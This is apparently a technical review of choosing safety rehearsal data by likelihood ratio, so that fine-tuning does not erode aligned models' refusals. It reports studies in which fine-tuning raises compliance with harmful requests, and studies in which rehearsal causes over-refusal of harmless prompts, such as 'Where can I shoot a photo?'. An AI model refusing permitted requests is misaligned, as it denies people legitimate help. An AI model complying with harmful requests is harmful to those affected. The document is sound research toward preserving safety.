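# Choosing safety rehearsal data for fine-tuning by likelihood ratio

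## Why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour and how rehearsal helps

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Most models that people fine-tune have already had safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for things like malware or a death threat. The safety-trained model is the *aligned model*, and the examples that a user or developer brings to fine-tune it are the *task data*. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the task data contain nothing harmful. A common remedy is *safety rehearsal*, mixing examples of the desired behaviour into the task data, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. Those examples come from a larger collection, the *candidate pool*, and in the simplest version the developer draws them at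 random. Domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that deals with moving a model from one kind of text to another, has a score for picking training examples out of a large pool with little compute. The same score might pick safety examples better than random selection does.

### What fine-tuning does to the probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt with a ready-made response and adjusts the model's weights so that the response becomes more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the aligned model's weights θ that minimises

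Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt of example i, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is a sum with one term per token. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicts the response. The *cross-entropy loss* is the same number with the sign flipped, and software usually averages it over the tokens.

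In this example, the answer to a request for a burglary guide is the refusal "I cannot help." The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability, aligned model | Log | Probability, after fine-tuning | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| cannot | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| help | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
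| Whole response | 0.108 | −2.23 | 0.0036 | −5.63 |

The loss on this refusal rises from 2.23 to 5.63, or from 0.56 to 1.41 per token. The whole rise comes from the first token, because the fine-tuned model has become unlikely to start with "I". Once it has written "I", it is as likely as before to complete the refusal. Some of the evidence below suggests that real damage follows a similar pattern.

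### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar set of instructions, weakened both models' safety somewhat less.

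Newer models are no more robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training was harsh. It updated every weight over five passes through the data, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by almost 14 points. LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, delays the damage more than it prevents it. With LoRA, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after the same 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000.

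How much safety a model loses also depends on the fine-tuning task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA. The attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems and 46.4% after coding, but only 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of settings in the preliminary studies for *DataRx*. They fine-tuned three aligned models (Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. They ran each combination at two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, which set the size of each training update. The larger rate did substantially more harm to safety in all three models and on most tasks. It also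 generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tunes the settings for task performance alone will tend to choose ones that undermine refusals. Mistral, which was much less safe to begin with, lost a good deal of safety even at the smaller rate. Before any fine-tuning, it answered 65.5% of the prompts in one harmful-request benchmark unsafely, compared with 12.75% for Llama3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Earlier work had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by task-specific fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the use of strong starting models and small learning rates, and their own results support this explanation.

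### What causes it

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may weaken safety behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, or because of a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more explanations from later work, including safety training that affects only the first few tokens of a response and a tendency to revert to behaviour learned in pre-training, where the model saw far more data.

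*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the loss of safety comes from the content of the training data or from the mechanics of the process, such as compressing the weights and adding LoRA. The experiment kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had the model, Llama-3.2-1B, write the answers itself. The model was then fine-tuned on its own answers, with five random seeds, and scored on how many of 440 unsafe instructions it carried out. Models tuned on their own answers were far less harmful than models tuned on the original ones. If the mechanics were to blame, the source of the answers should have made little difference. With the Dolly questions, safety even improved after the first pass through the data, though it ended slightly below its starting level.

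Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage has to do with the newness of the content. The mathematics of the loss gives a reason to expect their result. Averaged over responses y that a model samples from its own distribution, the gradient of the log-likelihood is exactly zero:

E[∇ log p(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Each of the model's own answers still changes the weights, but at the start of training these changes tend to cancel out, whereas answers from another source push the weights consistently in one direction. The experiment therefore suggests that the mechanics of fine-tuning don't cause most of the harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from the content of the new answers or from how far they move the model. It also covers only one very small model. The paper describes that model as instruction-tuned but links to the plain Llama-3.2-1B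 checkpoint, not the "Instruct" version, so there may not have been much safety training to lose. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI has built safeguards into that service.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes safety behaviour inaccessible rather than erasing it. In their account, the damaged model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that into a refusal. They copied the final-layer state of the aligned model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because the final layer's state almost determines the next token, so copying it would restore nearly any difference between two models. A simpler test is more convincing. They forced the damaged model to begin its reply with an apology and changed nothing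 else. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version with 10,000 extra refusals in its safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with only 256. Further training on just ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero after the 100-example run. Those examples repaired the model after fine-tuning and were not rehearsed during it, but the result makes it plausible that a handful of examples could be enough.

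### Where safety rehearsal comes from

Researchers in continual learning, who study how to train one model on a sequence of tasks, have long replayed some old examples alongside the new ones. For safety, the usual starting point is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which took 20,000 Alpaca examples and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the responses, which were mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially, with no visible loss on standard benchmarks. This was not strictly rehearsal, because the models, LLaMA and Falcon, had no safety training to preserve.

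Qi and colleagues tested the idea on an aligned model by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of Alpaca and the same safety data. The share of worst-graded replies was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning without safety data. It was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Rehearsal helped, but it recovered less than half of the loss, and using 1,000 examples instead of 250 did not improve the result.

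Other versions of rehearsal work much better. Alssum and colleagues added safety examples equal to 5% of the task data and cut the attack success rate after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.5%. But their method stores the aligned model's raw output scores for each safety example and penalises the new model for departing from them, whereas plain rehearsal uses only the text of the response.

In plain rehearsal, training minimises the task loss plus λ times the safety loss. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, note that if safety examples make up a share r of the training set, then λ = r / (1 − r), so a share of one tenth gives the safety loss about 0.11 times the weight of the task loss. They also use a theoretical bound on how much safety the model loses. The bound tightens as λ grows and loosens as the rehearsed examples become less like those in the original safety training. Developers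 seldom publish that original data, even for models with open weights, so most people have to use public safety datasets instead.

### Random mixing is unreliable

That substitution can make a model less safe. In preliminary studies, Zhang and colleagues drew safety examples at random from three public datasets. Some combinations of dataset, model and task gave a large safety gain, others gave little, and some were worse than using no safety data. In their main experiments, they measured this effect for two of the datasets, using one safety example for every 100 task examples. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks.

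| Model | Task data only | With random BeaverTails examples | With random Aegis examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

Fang and colleagues found much the same with a larger share of safety data, one tenth of the training set. BeaverTails made three of their four models more harmful. Aegis made three less harmful but raised OLMo2's share of harmful replies from 0.95% to 2.53%. OLMo2 is the only model in their study whose original safety data are public, and rehearsing those data lowered the share to 0.60%.

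One problem is that some "safety" data are not safe. Zhang and colleagues print a candidate example in which the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe response starts to help. Training on such pairs reinforces compliance with harmful requests. A selection method that only removed these pairs would look good beside random mixing, so when a selector beats a random draw from a pool that contains them, the gain may come only from filtering them out.

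The choice of prompts matters as well as cleaning. In a further preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues gave every harmful prompt the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed. In all three models, prompts that the model had been answering unsafely protected it better than prompts it already refused.

### The price, and the question of which examples to use

Training time is the lesser reason not to rehearse every example in the pool. Adding safety data equal to 5% of the task data lengthens training by roughly 5%, if the examples are of similar length. Fang and colleagues kept the total fixed by replacing a tenth of the task examples with safety examples, and in most cases task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

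Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a bigger drawback. With 2,000 safety examples, the model that Bianchi and colleagues trained responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal in a harsher setting, where a tenth of the task data was harmful. After mathematics training, the model with replayed safety examples refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, against 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary fine-tuning rate is low partly because that model complied with nearly everything, including harmful requests. But a method that replayed no safety examples was about as safe as replay in that test and refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts, which suggests that the safety examples themselves caused the over-refusal.

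Adding more safety examples does not reliably make a model safer. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% in the mathematics runs, Llama3's rate of harmful replies on one benchmark rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

Because the rehearsal budget is small, the choice of examples matters a lot. The proposed method, borrowed from domain adaptation, needs two *reference models*, which only score examples and are never deployed. The *target model* is tuned on a small trusted sample of the behaviour to be preserved, and the *background model* represents ordinary text or behaviour. Each model computes the log-likelihood of every candidate, as in the table for "I cannot help.", and the difference between the two values is the candidate's score. Scoring an example takes one forward pass through each model, with no gradients or generated text. The question is whether this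 score can identify the safety examples worth rehearsing.

There seems to be no published experiment that ranks a pool of safety examples by a likelihood ratio, rehearses the top ones during supervised fine-tuning and then measures how much of the model's safety behaviour remains. *DataRx* reviews selection methods based on response length, topic balance, similarity to the task data and prompts that cause the model to fail, but none based on a likelihood ratio. Its own method ranks examples by the model's internal activations. The case for likelihood-ratio selection therefore has to rest on indirect evidence from work that uses likelihood ratios to select other kinds of data and work that uses other scores to select safety examples.

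## How a likelihood ratio scores an example

The likelihood-ratio score comes from machine translation and speech recognition, where systems used a separate language model to rate how natural their output was. That model worked best when its training text resembled the text it had to rate, but such text was usually scarce, while general text was plentiful. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, found a way to pick out, with little computation, the general sentences that most resemble the scarce ones. Their language models were tables of word-sequence counts and their work did not concern safety, but later methods for neural networks use the same formula.

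### Cross-entropy difference

The method needs a target model trained on the scarce, in-domain text and a background model trained on a random sample of the general text. Each model gives every general sentence s a cross-entropy loss per word, H_T(s) or H_B(s). The score is the difference between the two losses:

H_T(s) − H_B(s)

Moore and Lewis keep the sentences that score below a threshold, which they set by testing how well the selection helps to predict held-out in-domain text. Low scores are good because these are losses. With the sign reversed, high scores are good:

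(1/n) [log p_T(s) − log p_B(s)]

Here n is the number of words. Without the factor 1/n, this is the plain likelihood-ratio score.

Their experiment used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the in-domain text and 3.4 billion tokens of news as the pool. They gave both models the same vocabulary and about the same amount of training text, so that differences in loss would reflect the kind of text and not the size of the model. They then trained a new model on each selection and measured its *perplexity* on unseen parliamentary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. The table gives the best result for each method.

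| How they chose the news sentences | Share of the news text used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 135 |
| Likelihood under the target model alone | 36% | 124 |
| Change in fit to the parliamentary text when the sentence is removed | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

The second row shows why one model is not enough. The log-likelihood under the target model splits into two parts:

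log p_T(s) = [log p_T(s) − log p_B(s)] + log p_B(s)

The part in brackets measures how characteristic the sentence is of the target text, and the last term measures how predictable it is as ordinary text. Ranking by the target model alone therefore favors sentences made of common words in a common order. Suppose a stock phrase has a log-likelihood of −1.0 per word under both models, and a sentence about parliamentary procedure has −2.0 under the target model and −3.5 under the background model. The target model alone ranks the stock phrase first, but subtracting the background log-likelihood gives the stock phrase 0 and the procedural sentence 1.5. The same problem arises in a pool of safety examples, because a bland, fluent reply can easily be more probable than a careful refusal of an unusual request. Neural models still have this weakness. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues,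 2024) found that selecting by the target model alone did no better than random selection.

A drawback of subtraction is that the score measures only how the two models differ. Axelrod (2017) points out in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* that if the two training corpora come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the sentences can't be ranked. If both models have had the same safety training, they will give a refusal nearly the same probability, and it will score near zero however important it is.

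### The ratio as an importance weight

Moore and Lewis justify the score with Bayes' rule. Imagine that the pool contains a hidden subset that is statistically just like the target text. The probability that sentence s belongs to this subset is

P(hidden | s) = P(hidden) × p_T(s) / p_B(s)

If the hidden subset makes up 1% of the pool and a sentence's ratio is 30, the probability that the sentence belongs to the subset is 30%. Nobody knows the size of the subset, but it is the same for every sentence, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by this probability.

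Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, derive the ratio in another way, which also shows what to do with it. The aim is a low average loss on the target distribution T, but most of the available examples come from a different distribution D. Multiplying and dividing by P(y | D) gives

Σ P(y | T) · loss(y) = Σ P(y | D) · w(y) · loss(y), where w(y) = P(y | T) / P(y | D)

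The average loss on the target therefore equals a weighted average loss on the pool. This is *importance sampling*, a standard statistical technique, and w(y) is the importance weight. The equality is exact if every text that can occur under T can also occur under D, since weighting can't supply a kind of refusal that the pool lacks.

Suppose a pool of 100 safety responses contains 80 curt refusals and 20 constructive ones, which also suggest something safe. In the target behaviour, 40% of responses are curt and 60% are constructive. A curt refusal then has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a constructive one has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the model's loss is 1 on curt refusals and 2 on constructive ones, its average loss on the target is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The weighted average over the pool is also 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.6.

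A simpler method replaces the weights with a cut-off, keeping only examples with a weight above 1. This keeps the 20 constructive refusals and drops the 80 curt ones, although curt refusals make up 40% of the target behaviour. Grangier and Iter identify this as the main drawback of a cut-off, because the discarded low-weight examples may together account for most of the weighted loss. But a cut-off also stops a single example with a huge weight from dominating the training. Such weights arise because a target model trained on a small sample tends to overfit it and give huge weights to anything similar. Grangier and Iter think researchers adopted the cut-off for convenience, because most software for training word-count models could not handle weighted examples.

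Uneven weights also reduce the amount of information in the pool. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate of the same precision:

nₑ = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example above, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 200, so nₑ is only 50 for the 100 examples. According to Grangier and Iter, weighting the pool gives a more precise estimate than using the target set directly only if nₑ is much larger than the target set. A developer with 500 trusted safety examples could rehearse those directly, so selecting from a pool is worth the trouble only if the pool adds a good deal more. A very small target set makes it easier for nₑ to be large enough by comparison, but leaves too little data to estimate the weights well.

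A practical way to estimate the ratio is to fine-tune a copy of the background model on the target set and use the copy as the target model. Without fine-tuning, the two models are identical, so every weight is 1 and the selection is random. If the copy is fine-tuned for too many steps, it memorises the target set, and only near-copies of those examples get a high weight.

### The link to influence functions

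An importance weight measures resemblance. A developer choosing rehearsal data wants to know something else, namely whether training on an example will help. *Influence functions* address that question directly. They estimate how the loss on a test example y′ would change if a training example y counted for slightly more:

I(y, y′) = −∇loss(y′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(y)

The gradients give the direction in which each example pushes the weights, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for the curvature of the loss. A negative value means giving y more weight in training lowers the loss on y′. Calculating this for a large model takes a lot of compute.

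Grangier and Iter show that the likelihood-ratio score approximates the same quantity. Start with a background model with weights θ and take one small gradient step on the target set, with learning rate λ. If g(y) is the gradient of log p(y) at θ, and ḡ is its average over the target set, the step changes the weights by λḡ. To first order, the log-likelihood of a candidate y then changes by

log p_T(y) − log p_B(y) ≈ λ ḡ · g(y)

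The left side is the likelihood-ratio score. The right side is a dot product, so swapping the training and test gradients doesn't change it. One step of training on the candidate would therefore raise the average log-likelihood of the target set by the same amount. This means the score estimates how much training on a candidate would help, without training on it. If H is the identity matrix, the score equals the average influence on the target set multiplied by −λ.

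The link is less exact in practice. It holds for a single training step, but real target models take many. It also assumes that curvature is equal in all directions. The gradients are computed at the background model, so the score describes training that starts from that model. In safety rehearsal, training starts from the aligned model, and training on the task data then changes its parameters.

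Grangier and Iter also point out that if the approximation held exactly, every example with a weight below 1 would make the model worse on the target, which is not what people usually observe. They suggest that effects beyond a single update explain the discrepancy. The invented pool of refusals shows how this can happen. Once a model has learned the pool's 80% share of curt refusals, training on one more pushes it further from the target mix, but removing all of them pushes it too far the other way.

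### Deriving the score from the goal of selection

Brandfonbrener and colleagues start from the set of examples to be chosen and derive a score for each one. Their method, CoLoR-Filter (conditional loss reduction filtering), selects web text for training a language model from scratch. This task differs from safety rehearsal, but the derivation shows each simplification clearly. Here, T is the target set, B is the background data and S is the chosen subset of the pool.

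1. The goal is to choose the n examples that maximise log Pr(T | S), the log-probability of the target set for a learner trained on S. This already involves a stand-in, because what matters in the end is performance on a task. In the safety case, the likelihood of sample refusals would stand in for the attack success rate.

2. Bayes' rule gives log Pr(T | S) = log Pr(S | T) − log Pr(S) + log Pr(T). The last term is the same for every S and drops out. This step is exact, and it does most of the work. Instead of training a model on every possible S and testing it on T, one can train on T and test on S.

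3. Each remaining term is an average over possible model weights θ. For example, Pr(S | T) = ∫ Pr(S | θ) Pr(θ | T) dθ. This is exact if the examples are related to one another only through θ.

4. The second term uses a prior over weights, which describes what the learner knows before it has any data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace this blank starting point with one informed by B. This *empirical prior* is a modelling choice. It lets both reference models start with a general knowledge of language, which a small target set could never teach them.

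5. A single trained model replaces each average over all possible weights. The background model is trained on B, and the target model is the background model after fine-tuning on T. This *point estimate* is the main approximation. The quantity to maximise is now log p_T(S) − log p_B(S).

6. Treating the examples as independent turns the probability of a set into a product, and its logarithm into a sum:

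 Σ [log p_T(x) − log p_B(x)], over all x in S

A subset's score is the sum of its examples' scores, so the best subset of size n contains the n highest-scoring examples. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 examples from 10,000, but finding the best 100 requires only scoring and sorting the 10,000 examples. However, the score ignores overlap between examples, so a near-duplicate counts as much as the original. In practice, CoLoR-Filter scores only a random part of the pool, τ times as large as the budget, and keeps the best n. A larger τ makes the selection stricter but requires scoring more examples.

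The derivation assumes that the learner trains only on S. In rehearsal, the learner is an aligned model that also trains on task data, so the quantity to maximise is the probability of the target set given the aligned model, the task data and S. Repeating steps 2 to 6 with those conditions gives the same formula but changes how the two models should be trained. The ideal background model would be the aligned model after fine-tuning on the task data, and the ideal target model would also have learned from the target set.

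### DSIR: counting words and sampling

The method known as DSIR, from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, also computes importance weights, but without neural networks. It breaks each text into single words and adjacent pairs. "Alice is eating" becomes five items: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning text into a number, assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets. DSIR counts how often each bucket occurs in the target text and in the pool. If those frequencies are p[j] and q[j], and a text has z[j] items in bucket j, its log-weight is

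log w = Σ z[j] · log(p[j] / q[j])

DSIR then samples texts at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the invented pool of refusals, the 80 curt refusals have a total weight of 40 and the 20 constructive ones have a total weight of 60. The first draw therefore picks a curt refusal 40% of the time, which is the share of curt refusals in the target. If DSIR instead took the texts with the highest weights first, it would pick all 20 constructive refusals before any curt ones.

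Xie and colleagues tested DSIR by further training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the selected text and then fine-tuning it on eight classification tasks. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with text that experts had chosen for each domain and 82.6 with randomly chosen text. Using the texts scored highest by a classifier trained to recognise the target gave 83.7, so sampling had no clear advantage over taking the top-scoring texts. Xie and colleagues suggest that variety may matter less when the target domain is narrow. Safety rehearsal is narrow in that most responses are refusals, but the harmful requests vary widely.

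Word counts are also a crude measure of safety behaviour. "I can help you with that" and "I can't help you with that" differ by only one word. A refusal gets the same counts whether the request was for malware or a cake recipe, so DSIR can't measure whether a response fits its prompt.

### RHO-LOSS: scoring during training

A score computed once, before training, can't take account of what the model has learned since. The method of Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, recomputes it at every step. Training draws a large random batch, scores each example and updates the model only on the highest-scoring ones. The score, called the reducible holdout loss or RHO-LOSS, is

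loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on held-out data

Since a loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is again a likelihood ratio. The held-out model is the target model, and the model in training is a background model that keeps changing.

The derivation also begins with Bayes' rule, applied to one example at a time, and makes three approximations. First, it uses a single model, trained in the ordinary way, instead of an average over all possible weights. Second, the held-out model is trained only on the held-out data, although in theory it should also be trained on everything the current model has seen. Third, the held-out model can be much smaller than the current model.

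Three kinds of example get low scores. Examples the model has already learned have a low current loss. Examples with wrong labels have a high loss under both models, because a model can't learn to predict those mistakes from held-out data. Examples unlike anything in the held-out data also have a high loss under both. Selecting by high current loss alone would favour the last two kinds. On a large set of clothing photographs with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS needed one eighteenth as many training steps as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

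Those experiments covered image classification and short text classification, with held-out data from the same source as the training data, and none aimed to preserve an old skill. But a score that follows the current model is clearly appealing for rehearsal. In the example near the start, the loss on the refusal "I cannot help." rose from 2.23 to 5.63 during fine-tuning. If its loss under a fixed target model is 2.00, its RHO-LOSS score rises from 0.23 to 3.63 as the model forgets it, and falls again once rehearsal has restored it. A score computed once from two fixed models would not change. The drawback is that RHO-LOSS has to score examples during training, whereas CoLoR-Filter can score the whole pool in parallel beforehand.

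### Scoring a response to its prompt

Fine-tuning on a prompt x and a response y usually trains only on the response, and the score can follow suit. Each model reads the prompt and the response together, but only the response tokens count:

score(x, y) = log p_T(y | x) − log p_B(y | x)

RHO-LOSS already has this form. It is not the full importance weight, as Grangier and Iter show by factoring the weight for the pair:

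P(x, y | T) / P(x, y | D) = [P(x | T) / P(x | D)] × [P(y | x, T) / P(y | x, D)]

The response-only score drops the first factor, which measures how typical the prompt is of the target set. The two versions agree only if prompts have the same distribution in the pool and the target set.

Grangier and Iter note that dropping the prompt factor suits a pool whose main fault is bad responses, such as mistranslations. Public safety datasets have a similar fault, as the reply about the insect in the food showed. A target model tuned on real refusals should give such a reply a low probability, which would lower its rank. The response-only score is weaker where the choice of prompts matters, as it did when Zhang and colleagues paired every prompt with the same refusal. The score can still vary across those examples, because the prompt affects the refusal's probability, but it doesn't account for whether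 the pool has too many or too few prompts of a given kind. Scoring the prompt tokens as well would restore the missing factor, but a long prompt could then outweigh a short refusal.

*Instruction-following difficulty*, another score for instruction data, looks similar to the likelihood ratio but measures how much the instruction helps a single model predict the response. *T-SHIRT* (2025) describes it as the perplexity of the response given the instruction, divided by its perplexity without the instruction. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction hardly helped. Selection methods treat examples with a ratio near but below 1 as informative and discard those with a ratio of 1 or more. The score doesn't use a target set, so it can't aim the selection at safety.

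### Total score or score per token

The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, so length affects the ratio too. Kirchhoff, Zhao and Wang (2015), in *Exploiting Out-of-Domain Data Sources for Dialectal Arabic Statistical Machine Translation*, write the length-normalised score as

(1/ℓ) · log(p_T / p_B)

where ℓ is the length of the sentence. Dividing by length can reverse a ranking, as two invented responses show.

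| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 100 |
| Log-likelihood, target model | −24 | −130 |
| Log-likelihood, background model | −40 | −160 |
| Total score | 16 | 30 |
| Score per token | 0.8 | 0.3 |

B has the higher total score only because it has five times as many tokens as A. A scores higher per token. On average, the target model makes each token of A about 2.2 times as probable as the background model does (e^0.8), compared with 1.35 times for B (e^0.3).

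The derivations above all lead to the total, which measures the evidence that the whole response came from the target distribution. A longer text gives more evidence. Dividing by length is a practical correction that is reasonable when the budget is set in tokens rather than examples. A budget of 100 tokens fits five responses like A, with a combined score of 80, or one response like B, with a score of 30.

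The totals are also implausibly large if taken literally. A score of 16 means that the response is almost nine million times as probable under the target model. DSIR-style sampling would choose between A and B in practically the same way as sorting by score. The scores differ by 14, so a draw weighted by the raw ratios would favour B by about 1.2 million to one.

The total favours long texts if most candidates in the pool are good refusals and score above zero per token, as A and B do, but it favours short texts if most candidates are unlike the target set. Moore and Lewis found a bias towards short texts in a sample of 1,000 news sentences. The total had a correlation of −0.92 with length, so the highest scores went to very short sentences. Most news sentences are less probable under a model of parliamentary speech than under a model of news, so each extra word tends to lower the total.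 Selection by the total was not significantly better than random selection. The per-word score had almost no correlation with length (0.04).

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared DSIR with a filter that removes documents whose word counts pull the pool away from the target. The filter closely resembles the removal method that came second in Moore and Lewis's experiment. In tests with 3.3-billion-parameter models and educational web text, DSIR and random selection both averaged 62.8% accuracy across the seven target benchmarks, while the filter averaged 64.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a length bias in its scores.

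Dividing by length doesn't completely remove the bias. Santamaría and Axelrod (2019), in *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection*, used the per-word score to select text resembling TED talks. Sentences averaged 19 tokens in the talks and 14 in the pool, but the selected sentences were shorter than the pool average. One likely reason is that an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short texts are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. If tokens varied independently, the standard deviation of the per-token score would be about 2.2 times as large for a 20-token response as for a 100-token response.

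The choice between the two versions of the score hardly matters in some of the main experiments, because both give the same ranking when every text has the same length. The CoLoR-Filter models use sequences of 512 tokens, and Xie and colleagues used examples of 256 tokens in the RoBERTa tests. Safety responses vary much more in length, from a four-token refusal to several paragraphs of explanation.

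Dividing by length also creates a problem for safety data that didn't arise in the older work. In the "I cannot help." example, the aligned and fine-tuned models differed only in their predictions for the first token. With the aligned model as target and the fine-tuned one as background, the refusal has a total score of 3.40, or 0.85 per token. Adding 96 tokens of explanation that both models predict equally well leaves the total at 3.40 but lowers the score per token to 0.034. Averaging therefore obscures a difference in the opening words, where fine-tuning may do much of its damage. Two alternatives are to score only the first few tokens of every response, or to compare responses only with others of similar length. Both would need testing on real safety data.

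## Choosing which two models to compare

The likelihood-ratio score measures quite different things depending on which two models it compares. Four pairs matter for safety rehearsal. In each row of the table, the score is a response's log-likelihood under model A minus its log-likelihood under model B.

| Model A | Model B | Meaning of a high score | What to do with high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
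| Safety-tuned model | General model | The response resembles the trusted safety examples | Rehearse |
| Aligned model | Its pretrained base | Training after the base stage made the response more probable | Rehearse |
| Safety-degraded model | Benign model | The response resembles harmful compliance | Remove |
| Aligned model | The same model after fine-tuning on the task data | Fine-tuning made the response less probable | Rehearse |

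### Safety-tuned against general

This applies Moore and Lewis's pairing with safety data as the target, so a response scores high if its wording is more like the safety data than like ordinary text.

The scores depend heavily on which general model is used as the background. A raw pretrained model has had little training in answering as an assistant, so comparing against one gives high scores to almost anything in an assistant's voice, including a polite reply with a cake recipe. Using a background model tuned on harmless instructions removes most of this effect, because both models then assign similar probabilities to an assistant's tone and format. The ratio then comes closer to measuring the difference between refusing and answering.

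### Aligned against pretrained base

Here the developer needs no target set, and for many open-weight models both halves of the pair are already public. The pairing also has a theory behind it, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and training favours responses with a high reward r(x, y), a number inferred from those comparisons. A penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. The model that strikes the best balance is

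π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The log-ratio is therefore the reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Researchers call β times the log-ratio the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues only need to compare responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. It doesn't cancel when choosing rehearsal data, which requires comparing responses to different prompts.

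Suppose, for example, that every refusal of a harmful request earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and β is 1. If the reference policy already refuses a request 90% of the time, then Z = 0.1 + 0.9e ≈ 2.55, and a refusal has a log-ratio of 1 − log 2.55 ≈ 0.07. If it refuses only 10% of the time, Z ≈ 1.17 and the log-ratio is 0.84. The two refusals are equally good, but the second scores more than twelve times as high because preference training had more to change. This is a defect in a measure of quality, but it could be an advantage when choosing rehearsal data, because high scores point to behaviour the model learned from safety training.

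Strictly, π_ref is the checkpoint where preference training began, normally a model that had already learned to follow instructions. If the pretrained base is used instead, the ratio also includes everything the model learned about being an assistant, which brings back the cake recipe problem. The intermediate checkpoint is a better model B if the developer has published it.

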